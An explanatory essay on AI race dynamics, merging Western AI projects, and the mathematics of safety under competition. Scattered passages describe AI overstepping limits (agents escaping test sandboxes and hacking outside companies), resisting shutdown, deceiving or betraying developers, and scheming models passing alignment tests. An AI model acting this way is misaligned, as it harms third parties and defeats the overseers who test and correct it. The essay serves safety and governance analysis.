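The outside researchers matter more to the story's good outcome than the merged compute does, though the story is often taken as an argument for merging. They arrive before the merger, and OpenBrain could have invited them at any time without taking over competitors' data centres. The merger mainly helps win back the lead that the safety work used up. American cyberattacks, which by February are slowing China's progress by 40%, also help restore that lead.

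DeepCent is also a merged project, but it fails. It has less alignment expertise than OpenBrain had before the outsiders came, and it can't slow down without falling further behind. Its managers want a method that barely reduces performance, so they pick one that everyone there thinks will work. The resulting AI is misaligned and later betrays them. The scenario therefore includes one merged project that succeeds and another that makes the kind of shared mistake critics of merging fear.

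OpenBrain also does not pause after it regains the lead. In April 2028 it builds a superintelligent model, and some people beg for more time to check whether the model is really aligned. The project continues because DeepCent is close behind. By then the president has chosen to try to defeat China rather than make a deal. China has considered going to war because it fears that the American lead will become insurmountable.

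The scenario is weak evidence in any case. AI Futures Project first wrote the race ending, which it found most plausible, and then looked for a path from the same starting point that left humans in control. The group says that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and isn't a plan to aim for, though it considers slowing down better than racing. Its later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, adds that an AI like Agent-4 might well resist being shut down. If it succeeded, the outside researchers would have exposed it too late.

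### Forethought's verdict

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson conclude in their Forethought note that a merger could either raise or lower the risk of AI takeover, depending on whether it would intensify the race with China and how harmful the race between Western companies would otherwise have been. Their best guess is that merging wouldn't reduce the risk much. They expect China to speed up in response. They also think that regulation could restrain Western companies, and that competition between those companies might sometimes improve safety as well as harm it.

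They lean against merging because it would concentrate power. A merged project would have no Western competitor and close ties to the government. It would also have no commercial need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. A small group inside could then try to seize permanent control, perhaps by training the AI to be secretly loyal to them. Alignment would then have succeeded in the narrow sense that the AI was doing what the people who trained it intended. *AI 2027* describes the same problem in its slowdown ending, where a committee of executives and officials ends up controlling superintelligent AI, and leaves open whether the committee gives up that power.

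How bad this makes a merger overall depends on how likely AI takeover is without one. Hadshar and Davidson put the danger from misalignment below 10%, lower than many people in the field do, and they haven't modelled the trade-off. As an invented example, suppose a merger removed a fifth of the takeover risk but added three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship. It would remove one point of takeover risk for someone who thinks takeover is 5% likely, and eight points for someone who thinks it is 40% likely. If both considered takeover and dictatorship equally bad, they could disagree about whether to merge even though they agreed about the merger's effects.

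Hadshar and Davidson think the choice between one project and several matters much less than how well either is carried out. A single project could be an unchecked monopoly or an accountable body with real limits on its power. Several companies could work under rules that prevent dangerous training runs, or under rules that waste safety researchers' time without preventing anything dangerous. Doing either well depends on a competent government. This weakens the common argument that projects should merge because the government could never regulate several companies well enough. A government that can't do that may also be unable to run one extremely powerful project safely.

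### Centralising only the first stage of training

One proposal, from the Forethought note, is meant to stop the domestic race without giving a single organisation control of everything. A central project would do only the pre-training and safety testing, and private companies would adapt and sell the models. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous amount of data before developers train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

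In a fuller version, more than five companies would compete to sell the adapted models and would run safety tests for particular uses. The central project could do only the further training its own job required, such as turning a model into an agent for AI research. It couldn't sell products, so it couldn't charge monopoly prices or use AI profits to lobby politicians. Nobody else in the West could increase the compute used for pre-training, so companies would have no domestic race to build larger base models, though the race with China would continue.

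The limits on the project might not last. Competing companies share access to their models because they would otherwise lose business, but the central project would share only because a policy required it. A government could change that policy, and the project would still have the country's most capable research agents for its own use.

Another difficulty is that alignment may go wrong mostly after pre-training. AI Futures Project guesses that a model is harmless when pre-training ends, and that later training on difficult tasks distorts its aims by rewarding success more reliably than honesty. If so, the proposal would centralise the safer stage and leave much of the dangerous one to companies competing for customers. The central project could partly make up for this by testing which later training methods are safe, but somebody would still have to make the companies use them.

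## How competition between developers affects safety effort

A company may decline to use a safe training method even when it knows the method works, because a competitor could pull ahead in the meantime. The temptation depends on how close the competitors are and how much each would mind losing. Researchers have built several mathematical models of such races. These models can show which circumstances would make companies more or less careful, but they can't predict how careful companies will be, because nobody has observed a race to transformative AI from start to finish.

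### The basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work builds on. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner runs its system.

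A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds the AI safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's success. A team doesn't care which team succeeds if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the other team to overtake. If the leader chooses s, the other team can finish first only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), since the leader's AI works with probability s. It will therefore hold back as long as:

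s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader picks the highest safety level that satisfies this condition, which is s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The other team could overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but winning would then be worth no more than 0.2 to it, and losing is already worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the leader chooses s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. At this lead, the leader takes full precautions only if enmity is 0.2 or less.

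These numbers are easier to interpret as months. One unit of capability equals the advantage a team would gain by skipping all safety work. If complete safety took ten months of work, a lead of 0.2 would be two months. When enmity is 1, the trailing team does no safety work and the leader does two months of it. When enmity is 0.5, the trailing team does two months and the leader does four. In both cases, the leader can do only two months more safety work than the trailing team, because that is the length of its lead. Enmity affects the leader's total by changing how much the trailing team does.

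The model assumes that a team can achieve total safety (s = 1) if it is willing to put in the effort. If nobody knows how to align a powerful system, no team can reach s = 1. Low enmity between teams would then lead them to use the methods that exist, but those methods might still fail.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk before the teams' capabilities are known. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. A larger µ makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners. The table applies their formulas with µ = 2, so the largest possible difference in capability is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

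| Number of teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know nobody's capability, including their own | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every column. When teams know each other's capabilities, the danger rises because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. The average gap between them is µ/(n + 1) for n teams, so in this example it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

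The race is more dangerous when teams know how their progress compares. If they know they are nearly tied, they can see that a small cut in safety would decide the race. A team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether reducing safety would change the result, so it is less willing to take the risk.

Both patterns have exceptions. Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Openness can also be safer than secrecy. With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's.

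Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging. Funders could also favour kinds of research in which cutting corners gives a team little advantage.

### When luck can decide the winner

In the basic model, the slightest advantage guarantees victory. Real research is less predictable, and a weaker team sometimes gets there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add this uncertainty to the model for two competing states. They give each a chance of winning that depends on the difference between their scores:

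P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × (A's score − B's score)))

Here m is decisiveness, or how reliably a better score leads to victory. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m = 1, 73% when m = 5 and 98% when m = 20. As m grows without limit, the formula gives the same result as the basic model, including a safety level of Δ/e for the leader.

Races are usually safer when luck matters more, because a state that cuts corners takes on extra risk for only a slightly better chance of winning. In the main numerical example, making capabilities public increases the risk when the race is more decisive (m above about 6) and reduces it when luck matters more (lower m). In a less decisive race, evenly matched states have little to gain by cutting corners, and a state that is far behind learns that it has little reason to try.

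The 1950s missile race shows how secrecy can make a race worse. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing large numbers of missiles. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build more missiles. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think verified information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race, but they chose this case to illustrate their model, so it doesn't test the model.

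It is unclear how decisive a lead in the AI race is. The top place on Epoch AI's index has changed hands often, which suggests that a small lead currently gives little lasting advantage. While that holds, publishing information about developers' capabilities might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. But a small lead could become decisive once AI speeds up AI research, and publishing the same information could then make a close race more dangerous. A disclosure rule that works well today may therefore need to change when AI becomes most dangerous.

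Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, each state's own precautions protect it less, so it puts less effort into safety. This seems closer to AI, where a company that isn't in the lead can still lose control of one of its internal systems.

### Competitors who fall behind

When capabilities are public, a longer lead always makes the leader safer in the basic model, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that it can make the race as a whole more dangerous. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. Each can use the technology now or learn more first, and can choose either the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one that it understands well enough to use more safely. A state that has fallen behind may then gamble on a version it barely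 understands before the leader has finished.

The gamble pays off only under certain conditions. Simplify the choice to a single attempt, which succeeds with probability p, causes a disaster with probability d and otherwise fails harmlessly, in which case the leader wins. Losing costs the trailing state e and a disaster costs it 1. If the state would certainly lose by waiting, it should gamble when:

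e × (p + d) > d

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 10%. A state with a 5% chance of success should stay out, because 0.5 × (0.05 + 0.1) is less than 0.1, but a state with a 30% chance should gamble, because 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.1) is more than 0.1. The more dangerous competitor is therefore the one that is behind but still capable of winning. If it caught up, it could use a weaker and better understood version, and the shared risk would fall.

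*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk, because states may respond by using more dangerous versions of it. In one example with low enmity, both states always use their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17% per attempt, and hold back if the chance is above about 20%. Safety research that cut this chance from 21% to 16% would raise the total risk, because the states would use the most powerful version more often. A large enough improvement would reduce the total risk.

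This result depends on states being cautious to begin with. When enmity is high, they may already be using the most dangerous version, and in that case better safety methods lower the risk directly. The result therefore doesn't mean that alignment research is usually harmful. It matters most for a method that makes a system look safe enough to deploy but leaves much of the danger in place.

There is a little experimental evidence about how competitors respond to falling behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development always brings a better result in the current round. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. The winner may then suffer a setback, which becomes more likely with each unsafe choice it has made. In a similar race, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development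 in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position, the opponent's behaviour and what happened in the first round. These findings came from exploratory analysis rather than preregistered hypotheses. The setback hurt only the player who took the risks, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about a danger that everyone shares.

### Whether companies can slow down together

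In the models so far, safety is mostly something a developer spends resources on to make its own system less dangerous. Companies can also become safer by developing AI more slowly, which gives safety research time to catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant rate, g, which is a fraction of that maximum. A disaster that ends both companies' profits becomes possible only when the more capable company goes beyond what safety research can handle.

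Whether the companies race depends on how dangerous racing is. Let H be the effective hazard, a single number for the rate of disaster when both race from the edge of safety. A company's own development raises its profits at rate α, and its competitor's development lowers them at the smaller rate β. Two cutoffs separate the possible outcomes:

| Effective hazard | What the companies can settle into |
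|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, since neither would stay at the safe pace forever |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or keeping to the safe pace |
| Above (1 − g)α | Keeping to the safe pace, since racing at all times no longer pays |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both companies would be better off if both kept to the safe pace, but they could still end up racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples with these values, a leader that slows down against a competitor that never does earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing, and this small loss is enough to keep the race going.

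In this middle range, the companies mainly need a reason to trust each other. Each could promise to keep to the safe pace as long as the other does, and to race otherwise. This works only if each can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model internally and releasing it, during which a company could secretly build a lead. The longer the delay, the more tempting it is to cheat, and beyond a certain length the agreement fails. Keeping the best models internal may help a company enter a pause with a longer lead, but it makes a shared slowdown harder to maintain.

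*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. A shared catastrophe hurts them equally, so it doesn't affect how they compare moving first with moving second. Fudenberg and Koh avoid this result because the leader in their model determines how much risk everyone faces as long as it stays ahead, and can reduce that risk by slowing down. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether one company's restraint protects anyone, or whether another company will cause the same disaster a little later.

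In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the reasons companies go too fast. Gan models three companies that each choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. A month's delay is worthwhile for a company if it lowers the total hazard (the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period) enough to make up for what the company loses by waiting.

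If one rule applied to all three companies, they would accept another month's delay whenever it lowered the total hazard by at least 0.0025. A company in the race requires a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much. Of this, 0.0025 comes from impatience and 0.005 from each company counting only a third of the danger its own speed creates. The remaining 0.075 comes from the hope of winning customers from the others, so at this threshold commercial rivalry matters far more than ignoring the harm to others.

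In Gan's main scenario, the racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the best common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If the rule can delay them by at most a year, the chance is still 47%. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its competitors slow down only partly.

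These figures illustrate how the model works and are not estimates of how dangerous AI is. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by AI Futures Project, then sets the strength of commercial competition so that the companies race at the assumed speed. The common rule also cuts the share of compute spent on capability research from 50% to 0.06%, nearly halting it. The model includes the companies' losses from this delay, but not what customers would lose by waiting years for better AI.

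In Gan's model, companies would unexpectedly slow to the same pace as under the common rule if they all immediately published all their capability findings. No company could get ahead, and each would have to consider the full danger of its own research because that research would move everyone forward. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, so they can still get ahead. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, who could read the published findings.

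### Races to the top

Competition can also make companies safer. Forethought suggests that companies might examine competitors' systems for faults, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products because customers want them. A race to the top happens when these incentives are stronger than the pressure to neglect safety.

The basic race model leaves out customers, but they are easy to add. Suppose that each unit of safety still costs a team one unit of score, but that customers' preference for safe products gives it back v units. The net cost is 1 − v, and the same derivation as before gives:

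s = Δ / ((1 − v) × e)

With a lead of 0.2, enmity of 1 and v = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 instead of the 0.2 it would choose at v = 0, so the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. If customers value safety enough that v reaches 1, precautions no longer put the team at a disadvantage. Something like this happened with InstructGPT, whose alignment tax was negative.

Customers reward the safety they can see. A customer will notice if a shopping agent fails to buy anything, and may switch to a competitor, but cannot tell whether a company's internal research model is tampering with its successor. So v could be high for reliability and close to zero for the kinds of misalignment that could lead to takeover. Competition might even make safety worse if companies trained their models to appear trustworthy and put less effort into finding out whether they were.

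Publishing safety research widens its effect, because competitors can use the results. A developer that publishes a method loses little of its lead if the method is no more useful to competitors than to itself. The incentive to publish is weaker when a safety method also makes models more capable, since publishing it would help competitors catch up. However, competitors would be most willing to adopt such methods.

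Companies that look for faults in one another's systems have a motive to exaggerate them, so a third party would need to be able to repeat the tests. Competitors can usually test only what a company has released, but much of the danger may come from models it uses internally. Giving competitors earlier access would also reveal how close they were to each other, which could push them to take more risks in a highly decisive race.

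### Rules for every company, and rivalry inside a merged project

The basic race model shows how regulation could reduce harmful racing without a merger. In the earlier case, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, if a regulator requires a safety level of at least 0.7, the trailing team can't gain ground by going below it. The leader can therefore choose 0.9, which is more than the rule requires, and still finish first. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to 10%.

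This works only if the regulator can measure safety, and nobody can yet measure how well a company has aligned a system whose work people can't check. A regulator could instead require things that are easier to count, such as staff or compute. In Gan's model, requiring every company to use 25% of its compute for safety rather than 5% would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, but the companies would also raise the share they devote to capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the compute from customers. A limit on speed would reduce the risk much further.

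The exact size of this response is uncertain, partly because the companies in Gan's model earn nothing from serving customers during the race. Real companies would lose revenue if they moved so much compute away from customers, so they would probably speed up less. Still, the companies in this model and the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* both respond to better safety by taking more risks elsewhere. A regulator that sets a minimum level of safety work should expect this response to cancel some of the benefit.

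Merging the companies wouldn't necessarily end the race either. Forethought notes that teams within a single project might still compete with each other. They could want the project to choose their model, give them more compute, or credit them with a breakthrough. But they would probably mind losing to colleagues less than companies mind losing to competitors. In the basic race model, if a merger lowered enmity from 1 to 0.2, a team with a lead of 0.2 would take full precautions even though it still had a rival.

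The manager of a merged project can also change what its teams compete for. Rivalry between teams could improve safety if the manager promotes people for finding faults before a model goes into use. But if the manager promotes whoever produces the most capable model, the race between the original developers could continue within the merged project.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to pace the frontier, or slow the growth of AI capabilities, so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh write that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown.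 Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead.

This looks like the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where companies would rather slow down together but each keeps racing because it expects the others to. If so, public statements supporting a slowdown could help by changing those expectations. But a company can make such statements without giving up a lead, and it would have reason to make them if it wanted its competitors to slow down while it carried on, or if it expected new rules to keep smaller companies out of the market.

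On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to Gan, it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but has no penalties and doesn't address how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord could lower the risk by increasing safety work, but it wouldn't slow the race, because each company would gain as much from speed as before. The model's inputs are invented, and its prediction would be wrong if, for example, auditors found problems serious enough that companies delayed their AI models to fix them.

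A company's pause would be better evidence than a call for one, but a single case would still be hard to interpret. The leader in the basic race model uses its lead to work on safety, the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* sometimes wait, and the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model sometimes keep to a safe pace, so all three models are consistent with a short pause by a company that is ahead. The company might also have paused because of a security problem or a compute shortage, and outsiders might not know how much progress it had given up.

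The same caution applies to a safety policy that lets a company resume development if a competitor catches up. The policy's wording alone wouldn't show whether it is an excuse to keep racing or the kind of conditional promise that sustains a slowdown in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It could be such a promise only if competitors make the same one and can check that everyone is keeping it.

How competitors respond would be more informative. If one company slowed down for several months and the others did the same without being required to, that would count against the models in which a company that holds back only lets a competitor win. If the others sped up to take its customers, the case for binding rules would be stronger. Even then, companies might behave differently later, because the models describe a contest for an enormous prize under a serious risk of catastrophe. A company that is careful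 when a few months' sales are at stake may not be careful when it believes the winner will control transformative AI.

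## How the number of developers changes the chance that one of them fails

Competition can make each developer less careful, but the number of developers would matter even if they were all equally careful. If five companies each build an AI that could take over, either all five have to get alignment right or somebody has to contain the systems that go wrong. A single project has fewer chances to fail, but if it fails, nobody else has an AI powerful enough to respond.

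### Drawing from an urn

A reader of Forethought's note on merging Western projects compared building advanced AI to drawing balls from an urn, where some balls are aligned systems and others are misaligned. More projects mean more draws. The reader thinks a misaligned system would do more harm than an aligned one would do good, so developers should draw as rarely as possible. The reader also thinks developers should use any aligned AI they get for alignment research, so that the next system they build is more likely to be aligned.

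If each of n projects fails with probability p, and their failures are independent, then:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 10%, the chance is 10% for one project, 19% for two and 41% for five.

n is the number of risky attempts, which can differ from the number of organisations. A single project that builds five generations of AI, each with an independent 10% chance of being misaligned, also has a 41% chance of at least one failure. So a merger helps only if the merged project makes fewer risky attempts than the separate companies would have. One might expect it to, because separate companies have no shared decision-maker who can tell them all to stop.

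Having several developers may also make a reckless launch more likely because they judge risk differently. Suppose a system is too dangerous to launch, but each company has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. With one company, the chance of a launch is 20%. With five companies judging independently, the chance that at least one launches is 67%. This problem is separate from the urn argument, which holds even if every developer judges the risk correctly.

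### When the risk per project changes

The chance that each project fails can depend on how many projects there are. If racing raises that chance from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one of five projects fails rises from 41% to 67%. Competition can also lower each project's chance of failing, for example when companies publish safety methods, but that chance would have to fall to about 2% for five projects to be as safe as one project at 10%. If secrecy or political pressure gave a merged project more than a 41% chance of failing, five companies at 10% each would be safer.

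The chance of a failure also depends on which projects remain. Suppose four companies each have a 5% chance of failing and a fifth has a 40% chance, so the chance of at least one failure is 51%. Merging the four safer companies into one project with a 5% chance would lower that only to 43%, because the riskiest company would still be operating. Closing the riskiest company and keeping the other four separate would lower it to 19%. A national merger could have the same weakness if the most dangerous project is abroad.

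### Failures with a shared cause

Companies that use similar methods may fail for the same reason. Suppose that, with probability r, all the projects have the same outcome because they rely on one method that works for everybody or for nobody. Otherwise, each succeeds or fails independently. Then:

P(at least one failure) = r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

The table shows the results for five projects with p = 10%.

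| Chance that all five share one outcome (r) | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 90% | 13% | 9% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

As r rises, it becomes less likely that any developer fails but more likely that all of them do. Similarity between developers therefore reduces the risk if a single failure is enough for AI takeover, but increases it if the world's safety depends on at least one developer succeeding.

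Developers have strong reasons to build similar systems. A failed training run at the frontier is very expensive, so a company catching up will tend to copy a method that has already worked. If companies use each generation of AI to help build the next, an early flaw could also persist. However, companies may start with similar algorithms and then train their systems for different jobs. It is unclear how much this later training would make the systems' aims differ.

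The evidence is better on whether current models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on several datasets. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one dataset and 60% on another, in each case about twice the baseline rate or more. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so better models may be worse at catching each other's mistakes.

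These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also accounts for how often models fail together. It divides the number of cases where both give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. Suppose two models each miss 10 questions out of 100, but have only two of those in common and give the same wrong answer to each. They agree on all their shared errors, but this measure is 2/18, or 11%. Comparing their answers would reveal a disagreement on the 16 questions that only one of them missed.

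*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with typically 0.1–0.3 between those of human forecasters. Asking all three models was only slightly more informative than asking one.

A majority vote can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

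All these tests measure mistaken answers, while misalignment concerns what a system is trying to do. Two models could make the same error about Colombian law even if only one of them was scheming. The results are better evidence about whether companies can rely on one another's AI to check safety research. If the models miss the same mistakes, a flawed alignment method could pass every check.

### Whether one failure is enough

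The urn argument depends on the claim that a single misaligned system could defeat the people and aligned systems opposing it. The reader of the Forethought note thinks attack is easier than defence, because people are easy to kill and an AI could gain a lot of control by threatening them or their families. Engineered pandemics also seem easier to start than to stop. If a careful company builds an aligned AI and another company builds a misaligned one three months later, the first AI may offer little protection. The reader concedes that killing everyone with current technology would be hard and that some defences would work, but thinks most of those defences amount to central control of AI development.

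The note treats a misaligned AI with no rivals as a greater worry than one that faces several powerful aligned systems. It also says that one responsible company could improve matters for everyone. The company could share an alignment method that works on more capable AI, show by experiment that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, or demonstrate commercially viable safety practices. Competitors would then find it harder to excuse unsafe development.

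The reader gave these three achievements 75%, 30% and 20% chances of meaningfully changing catastrophic risk if they happened. But the reader doubted that companies would give valuable methods to competitors, and expected experimental evidence to be unclear. The reader still disagreed with one author, who thought that the good done by one responsible company would outweigh the harm from one bad company for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

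A simple calculation shows how much the disagreement about containment matters. Suppose a failure by a single project always leads to takeover, and let k be the chance of takeover when some projects fail but others succeed. Then:

P(takeover) = P(all fail) + P(some fail, but not all) × k

With five independent projects and p = 10%, the risk is about 0.41k. This is lower than the single project's 10% if k is below 0.24, which means aligned systems would have to contain misaligned ones more than 76% of the time. A shared cause shrinks the difference in risk between the two arrangements but doesn't change this threshold, because five projects with one shared outcome are exactly as risky as one project.

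The threshold is lower when alignment is harder. With p = 40%, five projects are safer than one if containment works more than 57% of the time, because a single project would fail so often. Someone pessimistic about alignment may therefore have more reason to want several attempts, if the attempts really differ.

How far ahead one developer is could matter as much as how many developers there are. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) proposes a network of non-profit labs in several democracies that would develop defences against rogue AI. The labs would share their progress, so if one accidentally built a rogue system, the others would have systems at least as capable. If that lab were far ahead of the others, its rogue AI might face no serious opposition.

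Containment therefore works best when developers are closely matched, but that is also when a company can gain most by cutting corners. Bengio tries to avoid this problem by excluding commercial motives and forbidding the labs to seek military or economic dominance. His proposal is much less reassuring about today's companies.

Assuming that one failure is always enough also has drawbacks. Carlsmith considers a world in which anybody could turn an old phone into a misaligned superintelligence that could easily take over. Planning mainly for that world would lead towards highly coercive global control, which has many other dangers. He still finds it disturbingly plausible that the problem is extremely hard.

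### What several developers can learn from each other

A single project is a single point of failure, especially if it relies on one alignment method. If five projects try independent methods that each have a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 92%. The benefit depends on people recognising which method works, which may be difficult if scheming models can pass alignment tests.

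Bengio argues that research does well when groups pursue different approaches independently and then share their progress. But the more the labs copy one another, the more likely they are to make the same mistake. They could reduce this risk by sharing results while keeping some teams on different methods, although a lab might find it hard to justify funding an approach that currently looks worse.

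Security incidents in summer 2026 give a small example of how developers can learn from each other. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This led Anthropic to audit its own cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson). The audit found that Claude had breached outside organisations as far back as April. Anthropic might have taken longer to discover these breaches if OpenAI had not disclosed its own.

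The Anthropic and Meta incidents also shared a cause. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that configuration errors had given both companies' models internet access, while OpenAI's agent had exploited an unknown vulnerability. Irregular, a contractor that tests models for cybersecurity risks, said the Meta case involved the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed. Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Two developers that use the same contractor may have fewer independent safeguards than they appear to have.

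### Why competitors may not use a working solution

Even if one developer solves alignment, others can still build misaligned AI. Bengio makes this point in an essay discussed in *Yoshua Bengio how rogue AIs may arise*. A published method lowers the risk only for developers that implement it correctly.

A competitor is likely to adopt the method if it expects the reduction in its own risk to be worth more than the alignment tax. Suppose the method would halve the competitor's chance of disaster but lower its chance of winning the race by 8 percentage points, and that it cares equally about a percentage point of either. If the competitor thinks its current risk is 30%, the method cuts that risk by 15 points, so it will use the method. If it thinks the risk is 10%, the method cuts it by only 5 points, so it will refuse. A smaller alignment tax would make adoption more likely, and so would convincing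 evidence that the danger is real.

A single developer that refuses to use a safer method can account for much of the remaining risk. Suppose a method reduces each developer's chance of failure from 10% to 1%, and failures are independent. If all five developers use it, the chance that at least one fails is about 5%. If one refuses, the chance is almost 14%.

Customers might give developers another reason to adopt the method. The Forethought note suggests that a company could gain an advantage by proving its AI was aligned, since customers would benefit personally from using an AI they could trust. The reader doubted that more than 500 people could verify such a proof, and thought that perhaps nobody could. The reply was that most people could rely on a regulator or a government testing institute, as they already do for other technical safety claims.

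The AI 2040 roadmap describes four ways the leading developer might prevent misaligned superintelligence after handoff. The easiest is to share its alignment solution. If the alignment tax were low enough for competitors to adopt the solution, there would be many aligned AI systems under different owners.

If the alignment tax remains high, the leader might instead have to outrun its competitors. It would use its AI to advance so quickly, first in software and then perhaps in technologies such as nanotechnology, that their systems could no longer threaten it. But the tax would slow the leader down. According to the roadmap, competitors who refuse a solution with a high tax will very likely lose control of their systems, so failing to outrun them could be disastrous.

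A third option is regulation. The government could bar everyone except the leading developer from building such AI, which would reduce n but give one company enormous power. Or it could require all developers to use the solution, which would lower p without shutting any of them down. That would work only if the government could detect violations, including in projects it didn't know about. The rule wouldn't bind foreign developers unless their governments agreed to it too.

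The last option is for the leader to stop its competitors by sabotage, which could itself cause a conflict or amount to a seizure of power.

### Failures between aligned systems

Several AI systems can cause harm together even if each does what its own developer wants. Suppose ten AI-run companies share a river. Each can gain 3 units of profit by polluting it, but doing so costs each of the ten companies 1 unit. An AI that maximises its owner's profit will pollute, because the owner gains 3 and loses only 1 from its own pollution. If all ten pollute, each gains 3 but loses 10, for a net loss of 7. Aligning each AI better with its owner doesn't solve this problem, but an enforceable agreement between the owners could.

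The AI researcher Andrew Critch has described a larger version of this failure that doesn't require any single AI to seize power. In his scenario, companies hand more of their management to AI and increasingly trade with other automated companies. The resulting economy becomes too fast and complicated for people to control, and it gradually uses up resources they need to survive.

One objection is that the AI managers in such stories are misaligned in the ordinary sense, since their owners presumably want to stay alive, and this seems right for parts of the scenario. But an owner who can't stop the other companies may still prefer to keep competing, as in the river example. Aligned systems may also have to compete with misaligned ones already in use, which pushes their owners to drop any precautions that make them less competitive.

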